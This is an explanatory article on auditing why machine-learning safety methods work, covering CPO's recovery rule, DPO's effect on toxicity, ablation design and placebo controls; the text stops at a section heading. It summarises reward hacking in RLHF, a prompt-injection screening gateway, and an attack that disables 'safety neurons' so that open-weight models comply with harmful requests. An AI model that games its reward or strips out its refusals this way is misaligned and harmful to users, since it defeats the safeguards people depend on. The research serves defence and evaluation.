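# Safety methods that work for reasons other than their stated mechanism

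## What it means for a safety method to work for another reason

In machine learning, a safety method is a training procedure, or an addition to one, that makes the trained system behave harmfully less often. Researchers usually publish such a method with an explanation of why it works. Later experiments sometimes confirm that the method works but cast doubt on the explanation.

One example is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which trains simulated robots to pursue a goal while keeping the damage they do under a fixed limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) attributes this safety to the form of each training update, which carries a mathematical bound on how far the robot can overshoot the limit. CPO also has an emergency rule. Once the robot is over the limit, training ignores the goal and only reduces damage until the robot is safe again. In *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*,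 Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021) kept the emergency rule, dropped the special update, and judged the result "competitive" with CPO on a set of 12 tasks. The match is loose, since the stripped-down version broke the limit more often than CPO on nine of the 12 tasks and also got more of the job done on most of them. The special update may therefore contribute to safety, but much less than the original explanation suggests.

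A method's *stated mechanism* is how its authors say it prevents harm. For CPO, this is the bounded update. An *incidental component* is a part of the method or its training setup that the stated mechanism omits or includes only as a detail, such as CPO's emergency rule, usually called a recovery rule. The *protective effect* is the difference in harm between a system trained with the method and the same system trained without it, on a specific measure such as the number of times a robot breaks its limit.

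"Incidental" describes a part's place in the explanation of a method, which can differ from its importance. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes another method, CRPO, that alternates between increasing reward and reducing cost, depending on whether the robot currently seems to be over the cost limit. CPO's recovery rule makes nearly the same switch, but in CRPO the switch is the stated mechanism.

### Whether a method works and why it works

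To find out whether a method works, researchers train one system with it and one without, then count the harm each causes. This comparison doesn't show which part of the method reduced the harm. With CPO, violations would fall whether the bounded update or the recovery rule kept the robot safe. Repeating the comparison on more robots adds confidence that CPO works, but doesn't show why. A method can therefore reduce harm in every test even if the explanation for how it works is false.

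We can distinguish the explanations only where their predictions differ. A robot kept safe by the bounded update should seldom cross the limit, whereas one kept safe by the recovery rule should cross it repeatedly and correct itself each time, because the rule acts only after a violation. Sikchi and colleagues counted recovery steps over the first 400 updates and found that CPO took a great many, often about as many as the version protected only by the recovery rule. This hardly matters for a simulated car, but it would matter a good deal for a machine whose first violation injures someone.

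A theorem does not settle the question either. The CPO paper derives an update with firm guarantees, but because its steps would be too small to be practical, the paper substitutes an approximation with a weaker guarantee. Secondary accounts can omit such qualifications. For example, *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) credits CPO with "ensuring each policy update is safe", though it later describes the guarantee as one of near-satisfaction.

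The same problem occurs in machine learning outside safety research. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) criticizes papers for often presenting speculation as explanation. Its main example is batch normalization, a technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network during training. The technique's inventors said that it helps by reducing "internal covariate shift", a drift in the distribution of those signals, but never specified how to measure the drift. Other papers were already repeating this explanation as well known when some later work suggested it was wrong. The technique remained useful anyway. Lipton and Steinhardt also cite work by Melis and colleagues on language models, which traced a series of gains credited to new network designs to better tuning of the training settings.

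### Policies, rewards and limits

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates it with a thermostat learning to hold a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature and takes an *action*, turning the heater on or off. It then receives a *reward* of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 if not. The rule that picks an action for each temperature is the *policy*. The policy is essentially random at first, but over many attempts it shifts towards actions that have earned reward. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (parameters) that takes in a situation and outputs a probability for each possible action.

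Nobody tells the learner which action was correct, and its actions affect the situations it meets next. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that provides wireless coverage. Hovering over a crowd earns the most reward now, but the drone may run out of battery and fail its mission, so a detour to the charging station can be the better choice. The learner therefore maximizes total reward over time, usually counting later rewards somewhat less.

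The *policy gradient* is the standard rule for changing the parameters. In the form Lambert gives it, the change is a product of two things:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The first factor, $\Psi$, is a score for how well the action turned out. The second is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. A positive score therefore makes the action more likely, and a negative score makes it less likely.

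Suppose a thermostat has a single parameter $\theta$ and turns the heater on with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is 50% when $\theta = 0$. It turns the heater on, the room warms to 70°F, and the score is +1. The gradient factor is 0.5, so with a step size of 0.1, $\theta$ rises from 0 to 0.05 and the probability rises to 51.2%. Training consists of a very large number of small updates like this one.

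A second signal, the *cost*, represents safety by counting events the designers want to avoid, such as running into obstacles. The learner's task is to maximize expected reward subject to the constraint that expected cost is at most $d$.

$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi) \le d$$

$J(\pi)$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns, and $D(\pi)$ is its average total cost. Sikchi and colleagues set the limit on $D(\pi)$ at 25 in all their tasks, so a policy that incurs no cost in nine runs and 200 in the tenth satisfies the constraint, because its average is 20. The older Lagrangian approach subtracts the cost, multiplied by an adjustable weight, from the reward, and gives assurance only about the policy at the end of training. CPO is designed to keep the average cost near or below the limit after every update, which is a much stronger assurance.

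Many methods also restrict how far training can move a policy, and they usually measure the distance by *KL divergence*. For a new distribution $P$ and an old one $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Take a policy that answers a question "yes" or "no" with probability 50% each. If training moves it to 60% "yes", the KL divergence from the old policy is $0.6 \ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 \ln(0.4/0.5)$, or about 0.02. If training moves it to 90% "yes", the divergence is about 0.37. The probability has moved four times as far, but the divergence is about 18 times as large, so a restriction on KL divergence allows small shifts and strongly limits large ones. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It also depends on the direction of the change, since going from 90% back to 50% gives 0.51.

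CPO uses KL divergence to define a *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to the current policy that data from the current policy can be used to predict their performance. Estimates of reward and cost are unreliable for policies outside that region, because the robot has never behaved that way.

### Training a language model

A language model is also a policy. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model first learns to predict tokens from a vast amount of text, mostly from the web, which makes it good at continuing documents but not at answering questions. *Supervised fine-tuning* then trains it further on prompts paired with good responses, raising the probability of those responses token by token. The model learns to imitate these examples and gets no score for anything it writes itself.

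Reinforcement learning needs a score, and nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Developers get round this by learning one. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to assign each answer a number $r$ such that

$$P(\text{first answer preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

A lead of one point then corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the first answer, and a lead of three points to 95%. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the policy gradient makes high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Lambert, the standard recipe when ChatGPT was released used roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and about 100,000 prompts for each of the two later stages, though the paper that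 established the recipe used about a third of that number.

The reward model only approximates what people want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that developers want to raise a true reward they cannot access, so they train on a *proxy reward* instead. *Reward hacking* occurs when the model finds bad answers that score well, so the proxy goes up while real quality goes down. To detect it, experimenters use a *gold reward*, a more trusted score that they keep out of training.

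The usual defence is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The stated mechanism is that a model which stays near its starting point has less room to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Lambert notes that developers switch off the penalty in many recipes for training models to reason, where a program can often check the answer.

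### Four findings that are easy to confuse

"It works for another reason" can mean at least four things, and anyone who wants to reuse the method needs to respond differently to each.

A method's safety may come mostly from a different component than the one credited. Sikchi and colleagues interpret CPO this way, attributing most of its safety to the recovery rule. If they are right, an engineer could drop the complicated update and lose little. But the component that matters most can change from one setting to the next. *SafeExplorer* (2026) presents a training method for simulated robots that have a separate recovery controller for dangerous moments. When that controller was switched off for evaluation, most of the method's effect on two of the robots came from having them imitate recoveries, subject to a check on the outcome. On a third robot, the four-legged Go1, the largest contribution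 came from a formula for the value of a recovery, so an engineer who had tested only the first two robots would have kept the wrong component for the Go1.

The component named in an explanation may also produce the effect by a process other than the one described. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model, and it can make the model's output less toxic. Lee and colleagues (2024) attributed this to DPO reducing the activity of a small number of "toxic neurons". *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by setting only those neurons in the original model to their activity after DPO. In GPT-2 Medium, this lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.465, while full DPO lowered it to 0.210. The toxic neurons therefore accounted for 24% of the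 effect in that model, and for 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Most of the reduction came from slight shifts across the whole network. Nobody disputes that DPO was responsible for the reduction. The explanation that failed came from later researchers rather than DPO's inventors, so strictly speaking it was never DPO's stated mechanism.

Sometimes the protection is partly an artefact of how researchers measured it. Sikchi and colleagues started all the safety methods from a policy that was already safe, which they say is why their results for CPO differ significantly from an earlier benchmark. On their four tasks with a dog-like robot, none of the policies CPO produced in training broke the limit, but CPO also learned almost nothing, earning at most 1.4% of the reward of a learner with no safety constraint. A robot that starts out safe and barely changes will look safe under almost any update rule, so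 this result is weak evidence for CPO's update rule. It is still some evidence, because a Lagrangian method in the same comparison earned no reward on one of these tasks and still broke the limit with 90% of its policies.

Several parts of a method may each be enough on their own. RLHF often uses an algorithm called PPO, which includes *clipping*. Clipping cuts off the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one at a fixed bound, which leaves little incentive to change the policy drastically in a single update. The KL penalty also limits drift. Suppose that either one were enough to prevent reward hacking in some training run. An experimenter who removed only the penalty would see no change and might conclude that it was useless, and removing only the clipping could mislead them in the same way. Reward hacking would appear only when both were removed. Lipton and Steinhardt warn that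 ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method, is "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method", and overlapping safeguards show why it is not sufficient. The two safeguards would also not be interchangeable in a longer run. Clipping compares the policy with its own recent past, so many small steps can add up to a large one, whereas the KL penalty always compares the policy with the starting model.

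## How experiments assign credit to the parts of a method

In 2018, Lipton and Steinhardt listed failure to identify the source of an improvement among four bad habits of machine learning papers. They noted that peer reviewers value technical novelty, so authors tend to emphasize a complex new model even when the improvement came from data preparation, tuning or a better formulation of the problem. Authors who make several changes without testing each one separately can seem to have done extra work when they have done too little, and readers may copy every change when only one mattered.

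A *mechanism audit* tests whether a method's stated mechanism operates and whether that mechanism causes the method's protective effect. One experiment can rarely test both, so auditors combine several experimental designs.

### Removing parts, adding parts and testing every combination

A hypothetical method for training robots has a part A, which is its stated mechanism, and an incidental part B. Researchers train four versions of the method and count how often each robot breaks its safety limit. The last column, which is used later, changes one number.

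| Version | Violation rate | Violation rate if A alone were enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 40% | 40% |
| A only | 35% | 12% |
| B only | 12% | 12% |
| Both parts | 10% | 10% |

The most familiar ablation starts from the full method and removes one part at a time. In the middle column, removing A raises violations from 10% to 12%, and removing B raises them to 35%, so A gets credit for 2 points and B for 25. Researchers can also start from the plain baseline and add one part at a time, which gives A credit for 5 points and B for 28. Both designs correctly show that B has the larger effect, but their estimates differ because each part has fewer violations left to prevent when the other is already there.

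A *full factorial* experiment trains every combination, so it measures each part both with and without the other. The average effect of a part is the mean of its two measurements, and the *interaction* is the difference between them:

$$\text{A} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(40-35)+(12-10)\right] = 3.5 \qquad \text{B} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(40-12)+(35-10)\right] = 26.5$$

$$\text{interaction} = (40-35)-(12-10) = 3$$

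*SameFact* (2026), a study of how language models respond to the same safety facts under different interfaces, uses these formulas. The two averages add up to the whole 30-point improvement, and B accounts for 88% of it. The 3-point interaction is too small to need an explanation. In percentage points it looks like a slight overlap between the parts, but in relative terms A does slightly better alongside B, where it prevents a sixth of the violations (12% to 10%), than alone, where it prevents an eighth (40% to 35%).

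In the last column, A alone reduces violations to 12%, and so does B. Removing either part from the full method raises violations by only 2 points, so the usual ablation accounts for 4 of the 30 points and makes both parts look nearly useless. Yet removing both would return violations to 40%. Adding each part separately to the baseline overstates their contributions, crediting each with 28 points, or 56 in total. The interaction is now 26 points, and it stays large on the relative scale too. All four versions are needed to show that either part alone achieves most of the reduction.

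Redundancy of this kind occurs in real networks. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how the small language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, units that move information between words, are mainly responsible for producing "Mary". The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one measures 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

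Sometimes the only evidence that a method's parts overlap is that their individual contributions add up to less than the method's total gain. In *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026), a new method for mapping land use from images beat its baseline by 0.0925 on an accuracy score, but the losses from removing four parts one at a time summed to only 0.0284. The paper attributes the gap to parts that compensate for one another. That is plausible, but the researchers never trained a version with all four parts removed, and each figure comes from a single run.

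The number of versions in a factorial experiment doubles with every part, so four parts need 16. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses a standard shortcut, testing eight versions chosen to separate each part's own effect from the interactions between pairs, although some of those interactions can't be distinguished from each other. Researchers have also used a factorial comparison of PPO and its predecessor TRPO to separate the effect of clipping from the effects of coding details.

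### What it means to switch a part off

Removing a part is often not a single operation. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined a security gateway that their own research group had built. The gateway screens text for prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material that an AI agent will read. Simple rules handle the clear cases, and a small neural classifier judges the borderline ones, which made up 7,453 of the 25,000 test prompts.

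The classifier's measured contribution depends on how the gateway handles its inputs when it is switched off. If the gateway treats them like any allowed prompt, 674 decisions change. If the inputs stay unresolved, the gateway blocks most of them by default, and 135 decisions change. If the gateway follows its own procedure for a missing classifier, which treats every such input as an attack, 12 decisions change. An ordinary ablation table would report only one of these figures as the classifier's contribution.

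Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş therefore left the classifier in place and overwrote its answers, first with "malicious" every time and then with "benign" every time. The two runs differed on only 152 decisions, which are all the decisions the classifier's answers can influence. All 152 inputs were attacks, so even a perfect classifier in that position could not have beaten a rule that always answers "malicious". Installing a much stronger classifier changed 16 decisions. Most of the 674 figure came from the different treatment of the borderline inputs. Of the 19 layered defences they looked at, 16 had been tested by removing or isolating parts to measure their contributions, and none had been tested with a constant answer.

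Removing a part can also break something else. *Beyond receptive fields* (2026) describes networks in which a component shares an information path with the rest of the model. Cutting out the component after training also cuts the path, and the resulting loss differs by roughly a factor of ten from the loss of a network retrained without the component. Retraining shows whether the method needs the part, while cutting it from a trained model shows whether that model depends on it. An engineer deciding whether to drop a part from a training recipe therefore needs the retraining result.

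### Minimal baselines and placebos

A *minimal baseline* keeps only the component that researchers suspect is responsible for a method's results. Sikchi and colleagues built one by keeping CPO's recovery rule and dropping its special update. In the invented example, the minimal baseline is the version with only B. Its result is 12%, compared with 10% for the full method, so B alone is nearly enough. This doesn't show that A has no effect, because A could still be an adequate substitute for B, as in the last column of the table.

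Researchers who compare a method with a minimal baseline may also conclude that the two versions are equal because they do not differ significantly, even though a small, noisy experiment will miss almost any difference. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026), which compares simple baselines with published results for models that combine language models and graphs, warns that "a non-significant difference is not evidence of equivalence." Researchers can avoid this mistake by deciding beforehand how large a gap would matter and then checking whether their margin of error excludes a gap that large.

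A *placebo control* keeps the outward form of a component but removes the content on which the stated mechanism depends. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained language model agents by reinforcement learning with an extra target, text meant to teach them how their environment behaves. Agents given the true text scored 69.3%, compared with 76.0% for shuffled text and 73.4% for random words from unrelated environments, so learning about the environment cannot explain the benefit. Extra training passes without the added target gave 48.9%, and random noise of matched size in the updates gave 43.2%, about the same as no help. Training on some new text helped, but its meaning apparently did not matter.

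A placebo can also test whether the timing of an intervention matters. The system in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) detects when a software tool has failed without reporting an error, and it attaches a warning to the faulty result. The placebo was the same warning attached to a later result that looked normal. Across 57 tasks on each of two models, the correctly timed warning did 0.88 percentage points better than the placebo, with a 95% interval from −4.39 to 6.14. That gives no sign that timing matters, but the interval doesn't rule out a useful effect of five or six points. Placing the warning on every result raised task completion by 14 points on one model and 21 on the other, which suggests that how often the agent sees the warning matters more than when it sees it. Prompts used in training need a similar placebo, in which neutral wording replaces the active instruction.

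A control is useful only if it lacks the component being tested. *SteerCheck* (2026) audits a technique that changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its internal signals, and finds that the random directions used as controls pointed partly the same way as the chosen one. Comparison with such controls can make a real effect look less specific to the chosen direction than it is.

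### Matching how much the model changes

Two versions of a method can differ in how much training they get as well as in the part under test. Researchers can match the training closely, as *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) does when testing what a model picks up from another model's word choices. Its control models use the same prompts, number of examples, data order, optimizer and number of updates, and differ only in which word goes with which prompt. The strictest control also uses exactly the same words overall, but agrees with the original choices on only half of the prompts.

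Two models trained for the same number of updates may have changed by different amounts. Suppose a modification to RLHF halves reward hacking after 1,000 updates but also makes the model learn half as fast. Ordinary RLHF stopped at 500 updates might do just as well. To find out, an auditor can compare the two models at the same KL divergence from the starting model, or at the same proxy reward. However, if the method is supposed to work by limiting drift from the starting model, two models with equal drift should hack equally often, so finding no difference would support that explanation.

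Gong and colleagues instead matched their controls by damage, to show that the backup heads respond to the loss of three particular heads and not to any disturbance of similar size. From 5,000 random trios, they kept the 16 whose removal harmed the model by the amount closest to the real trio's. Removing the real trio identified the backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while removing the matched trios scored 0.40.

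### Measuring the stated quantity

Removing a component, even in a well-controlled experiment, shows only that the component matters. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) gives an example outside safety. An agent on a small grid has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball, and sees only the cells in front of it. A network with memory succeeded in 84% of test episodes, against 59% for a smaller network without it. The natural explanation is that memory lets the agent keep track of things it can no longer see, and the standard ablation seems to support this. On new maps and after longer training, the network with memory succeeded 95% of the time, while a version whose memory was erased before every step succeeded 67% of the time.

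However, memory also lets a network count steps. The step number is useful because the reward shrinks with every step and the episode ends after 32. When Reveron-Fonseca gave the version with erased memory the current step number as an input, its success rate rose from 67% to 91.5%. A memory-free network of the same size as the original reached 91.7% with the step number and 65.1% without it. The ablation had correctly identified memory as the component that mattered, but the explanation of why it helped was mostly wrong.

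Reveron-Fonseca also tested whether the trained network's memory contains information about time. A simple statistical model could predict the step number from the memory's contents with an $R^2$ of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. An untrained network gave 0.52, since its memory also changes a little at every step. This measurement shows that the information is present, but only the experiments with the added clock showed that it was useful. Reveron-Fonseca planned some of those experiments after seeing the main result, and all of them concern one task and very small networks.

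To test the explanation for a safety method, an auditor records the quantity that the method is said to control and checks whether the method does control it. For CPO, this quantity could be the policy's cost after each update. If the method does control it, the auditor then controls the quantity by some other means and checks whether this gives the same protection. Yang and colleagues did this for DPO by setting the toxic neurons by hand, which failed to reproduce most of the protection.

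A result from one trained model may not hold for another. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined ten training runs of a language model that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Networks of similar accuracy used one, two, or at least three attention heads to perform the same task. The paper also found that small samples can mislead. When a claim about a network's mechanism was false but close to the threshold for being true, simple estimates from 100 prompts supported it 38% of the time.

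### Errors that mislead audits

Unequal tuning is the oldest of these errors and is still common. LoRA fine-tunes a language model by training a small set of added parameters, and it has many published refinements. According to *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), many comparisons of these methods used fixed training settings instead of tuning them for each method, and plain LoRA may be good enough with a suitable learning rate (the size of its training steps). The same problem can distort an ablation, because the best settings for the full method may work poorly once a part is removed. One of Reveron-Fonseca's comparison networks scored 0.42 in validation at the best of the three learning rates tried and 0.31 at the next best.

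Experimenters also tend to run too few seeds. Reveron-Fonseca calculated that detecting a true difference of 20 points between the two agents would take 3 seeds, while 10 points would take 11 and 5 points would take 43. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of seeds, so if the invented robots varied as much from run to run, detecting the 2-point effect of part A would take around 270. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a large model, with 35 billion parameters, three times with identical settings. The results varied more between seeds than with any change to the data or recipe that it tested. Testing adds further randomness. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), the scores of already trained models on small mathematics tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across evaluation seeds.

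A part's apparent value can also change with the test data. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş built a second, simulated gateway from public classifiers and swapped the classifier that decides which inputs count as borderline. The swap raised the share of attacks caught from 91% to 94% on their main set of prompts but lowered it from 94% to 63% on an independent set, where it also more than halved the false alarms. In reinforcement learning, a robot trained without some part will behave differently and so meet different situations, which complicates the comparison. Sikchi and colleagues started every robot from a safe policy, which also changes the test.

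A tie between two versions of a method may mean only that the measurement has failed. *MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026) describes a detector of faked medical images that proposes changes to its own notes and tools, and adopts a change only if it passes a comparison with the current version. A bug in the scoring code made the two versions tie every time, and every proposal passed for a day. Chen and Feng now discard the comparison unless the current version reproduces at least 70% of the answers it is known to have got right. An auditor can take a similar precaution by including a version whose effect is already known.

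Many researchers test a rival's method by removing parts of it in the same paper that introduces their own, and they have little reason to test the two equally hard. Sikchi and colleagues, for example, removed parts of CPO while proposing a new algorithm. This doesn't make their result wrong, but a reader should check whether they put the new method through the same removals and tuned its baselines as much. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş and Reveron-Fonseca are more persuasive in this respect because they applied their controls to their own results.

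### An audit that the stated mechanism passes

A good control can also support an explanation. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) presents ABS-Align, a defence for language models whose parameters anyone can download. In such models, refusals of harmful requests depend heavily on a small share of the neurons, and an attacker who finds these "safety neurons" and sets them to zero gets a model that complies. ABS-Align first finds the safety neurons, then fine-tunes the model with DPO to refuse harmful requests while switching off more and more of these neurons, starting with the most important. It restores them all at the end. The stated mechanism is that the model has to rebuild its refusals in other neurons, so that they no longer depend on a small group.

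Any extra safety training might make a model more robust, and so might switching off any neurons during training. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested both possibilities on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They attacked each version by searching it afresh for safety neurons and removing them, then scored its answers to 313 harmful requests from 0 (refusal) to 1 (detailed and convincing help).

| Version of Gemma-2-2B | Attack score |
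|---|---|
| No defence | 0.71 |
| Fine-tuning with no neurons switched off | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning with random neurons switched off | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuning with safety neurons switched off (ABS-Align) | 0.23 |

The random-neuron version is a placebo control, with the same number of neurons switched off on the same schedule. Of the total reduction of 0.48, fine-tuning alone accounts for 0.19 and switching off random neurons for another 0.02. The remaining 0.27, or 56%, depends on choosing the safety neurons. Over-refusal doesn't explain the advantage either, because ABS-Align wrongly refused 4% of harmless test prompts, against 7% without switching off neurons and 6% with random ones. (The paper's text describes the opposite, but these are the figures in its table.)

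The comparison is limited because it covers only one of the four models in the study and gives a single figure per version. All the versions also share one set of training settings, and those settings affect the score a good deal. Training ABS-Align for longer raised its score to 0.32, and training it for less time raised it to 0.45. The control versions might have done better with their own settings.

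Another weakness of ABS-Align's placebo is that it matches the number of neurons switched off but not the damage this does. Switching off safety neurons makes the model much less safe during training, which gives DPO more to correct, while random neurons probably matter less. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its own random control, which removed an equally large part of the model's internal signals without matching how much the model used it. A better control for ABS-Align would switch off neurons that matter equally for some other ability.

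Results from other attacks support the claim that refusals have spread. On Gemma-2-2B, the score of a different neuron-removing attack fell from 0.50 to 0.05, and tripling the number of search rounds in the original attack raised its score only from 0.23 to 0.27. But ABS-Align also reduced the success of ordinary jailbreaks, which reword the request without removing neurons, from 42% to 13%, so part of the benefit may come from stronger refusals in general. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's control shows that the choice of neurons matters, as the stated mechanism predicts, but they inferred the spread of refusals through the network rather than measuring it directly.

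## Line search and recovery steps in constrained reinforcement learning

CPO has three safeguards: its special update, its recovery rule, and a line search that shrinks any update that fails a check. The recovery rule and the line search are incidental components.

### How CPO chooses an update

CPO runs the current policy $\pi_k$ for a while and records what happens. From these data it estimates the *advantage* of each action, which is how much more reward the action leads to than the policy's average choice in the same situation. It estimates a cost advantage in the same way. The ideal update solves

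$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]}{1-\gamma} \le d, \qquad \bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

$A$ and $A_C$ are the reward and cost advantages. Each is averaged over states that the current policy visits and actions that the new policy would take in them. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later rewards and costs count less, and $\delta$ sets the size of the trust region.

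Solving this exactly is too expensive for a neural network. CPO therefore treats reward and cost as straight lines near the current parameters, and the KL divergence as a quadratic curve. If $\Delta$ is the change in the parameters, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top \Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, and $c$ is the current cost minus the limit, so it is negative for a safe policy. The matrix $H$ describes how quickly the policy's behaviour changes as its parameters move. The solution has the form

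$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\lambda} H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$$

where $\lambda$ scales the step to fit the trust region and $\nu$ is the weight on cost. If the best step for reward already respects the limit, $\nu$ is zero and CPO takes the same step as TRPO, the unconstrained method it extends. A Lagrangian method adjusts its cost weight gradually from one update to the next, while CPO calculates a new one every time.

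Sometimes the cost is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region would bring it back. CPO then ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost fastest:

$$\Delta = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b$$

This recovery step applies when $c$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\delta\, b^\top H^{-1} b}$, the largest predicted reduction in cost from one step. Sikchi and colleagues describe the rule more broadly, as applying whenever the policy is over the limit. Their simplified method, BACKTRACK, follows this broader rule and otherwise maximizes reward alone.

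A small invented example shows the difference. A policy has two parameters, $H$ is the identity matrix, and $\delta$ is 0.02, so a step can be at most 0.2 long. The cost limit is 25. Reward rises by 30 per unit of the first parameter and 40 per unit of the second. Cost depends only on the second parameter and rises by 50 per unit. The table gives the predicted result of one step.

| Current cost | CPO | BACKTRACK |
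|---|---|---|
| 21 | cost 25, reward +8.7 | cost 29, reward +10 |
| 33 | cost 25, reward −2.8 | cost 23, reward −8 |
| 40 | cost 30, reward −8 | cost 30, reward −8 |

In the first row, CPO gives up a little reward to stay within the limit, while BACKTRACK exceeds it. In the second row, the policy is already unsafe, but one ordinary CPO step can still bring it back within the limit, so CPO still considers reward. The methods agree only in the third row. No step can reduce the cost by more than 10, so CPO's recovery rule starts at a cost of 35. BACKTRACK therefore removes CPO's special update and applies the recovery rule more often than CPO would.

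### What the guarantee covers

If the current policy leaves the first problem above solvable, and CPO solves it exactly, the next policy's cost satisfies

$$D(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any situation. The bound doesn't cover the errors from straight-line approximations and limited data, and it says nothing about recovery steps. *Constrained Policy Optimization* introduces the line search and the recovery rule to deal with exactly these errors.

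The bound is also very loose. In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) trained CPO on a task in which a simulated point earns reward for running in a circle but must stay inside a narrower safe area. They used $\gamma = 0.995$, $\delta = 0.0001$ and a cost limit of 5. If $\epsilon_C$ were as small as 0.1, the bound would allow a cost of 61. The episodes last 50 steps and each unsafe step costs 1, so no policy could exceed 50. In a setting like this, the theorem can't explain why CPO's costs stay near the limit, although the update it describes still might.

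CPO's original experiments used another safeguard, cost shaping. A learned model predicts the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, and CPO adds this probability to the cost to create a safety margin. The ablation in *Constrained Policy Optimization* tests only cost shaping. Cost shaping made up for almost all of the approximation error, but CPO came close to satisfying the limit without it. The paper also compares CPO with a Lagrangian method that has an equivalent trust region, and CPO held the cost near the limit much more consistently. This supports the stated mechanism to some extent, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the freshly calculated cost weight from that of the recovery rule.

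### What the line search does

A line search tries the proposed step at full length and shortens it until it passes a check. TRPO already used a line search. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), it accepts a step only if the estimated reward improves and the measured KL divergence stays within its limit. If no length passes, TRPO keeps the old policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) says that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally takes large steps that cause a "catastrophic degradation of performance".

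CPO's line search also checks the estimated cost. In the first row of the invented example, the full step targets a cost of exactly 25, so it fails if the true cost curve bends upwards even slightly. A step half as long has a predicted cost of 23. The check can catch this kind of error because it doesn't use the straight-line approximation. But it reuses data from the old policy without running the new one, so it can miss errors that come from a small sample or from situations the old policy didn't encounter.

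In an appendix to a paper about their own method, Yang and colleagues compared CPO trained with and without this line search. CPO learned to satisfy the cost limit slightly faster without it, but rewards varied much more between runs, especially on the circle task with the point robot. The line search tends to shorten steps, presumably including steps that would have reduced cost.

This ablation is clean but small, with each curve averaging five runs, and the results appear only as graphs. The trust region limit was 0.01, a hundred times the value in the paper's main experiments, and larger steps give a line search more to correct. Yang and colleagues suspect that the line search would not have a significant effect with smaller steps. On this evidence, the line search makes training more stable but does little to enforce the cost limit.

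### Two methods that use a cost allowance

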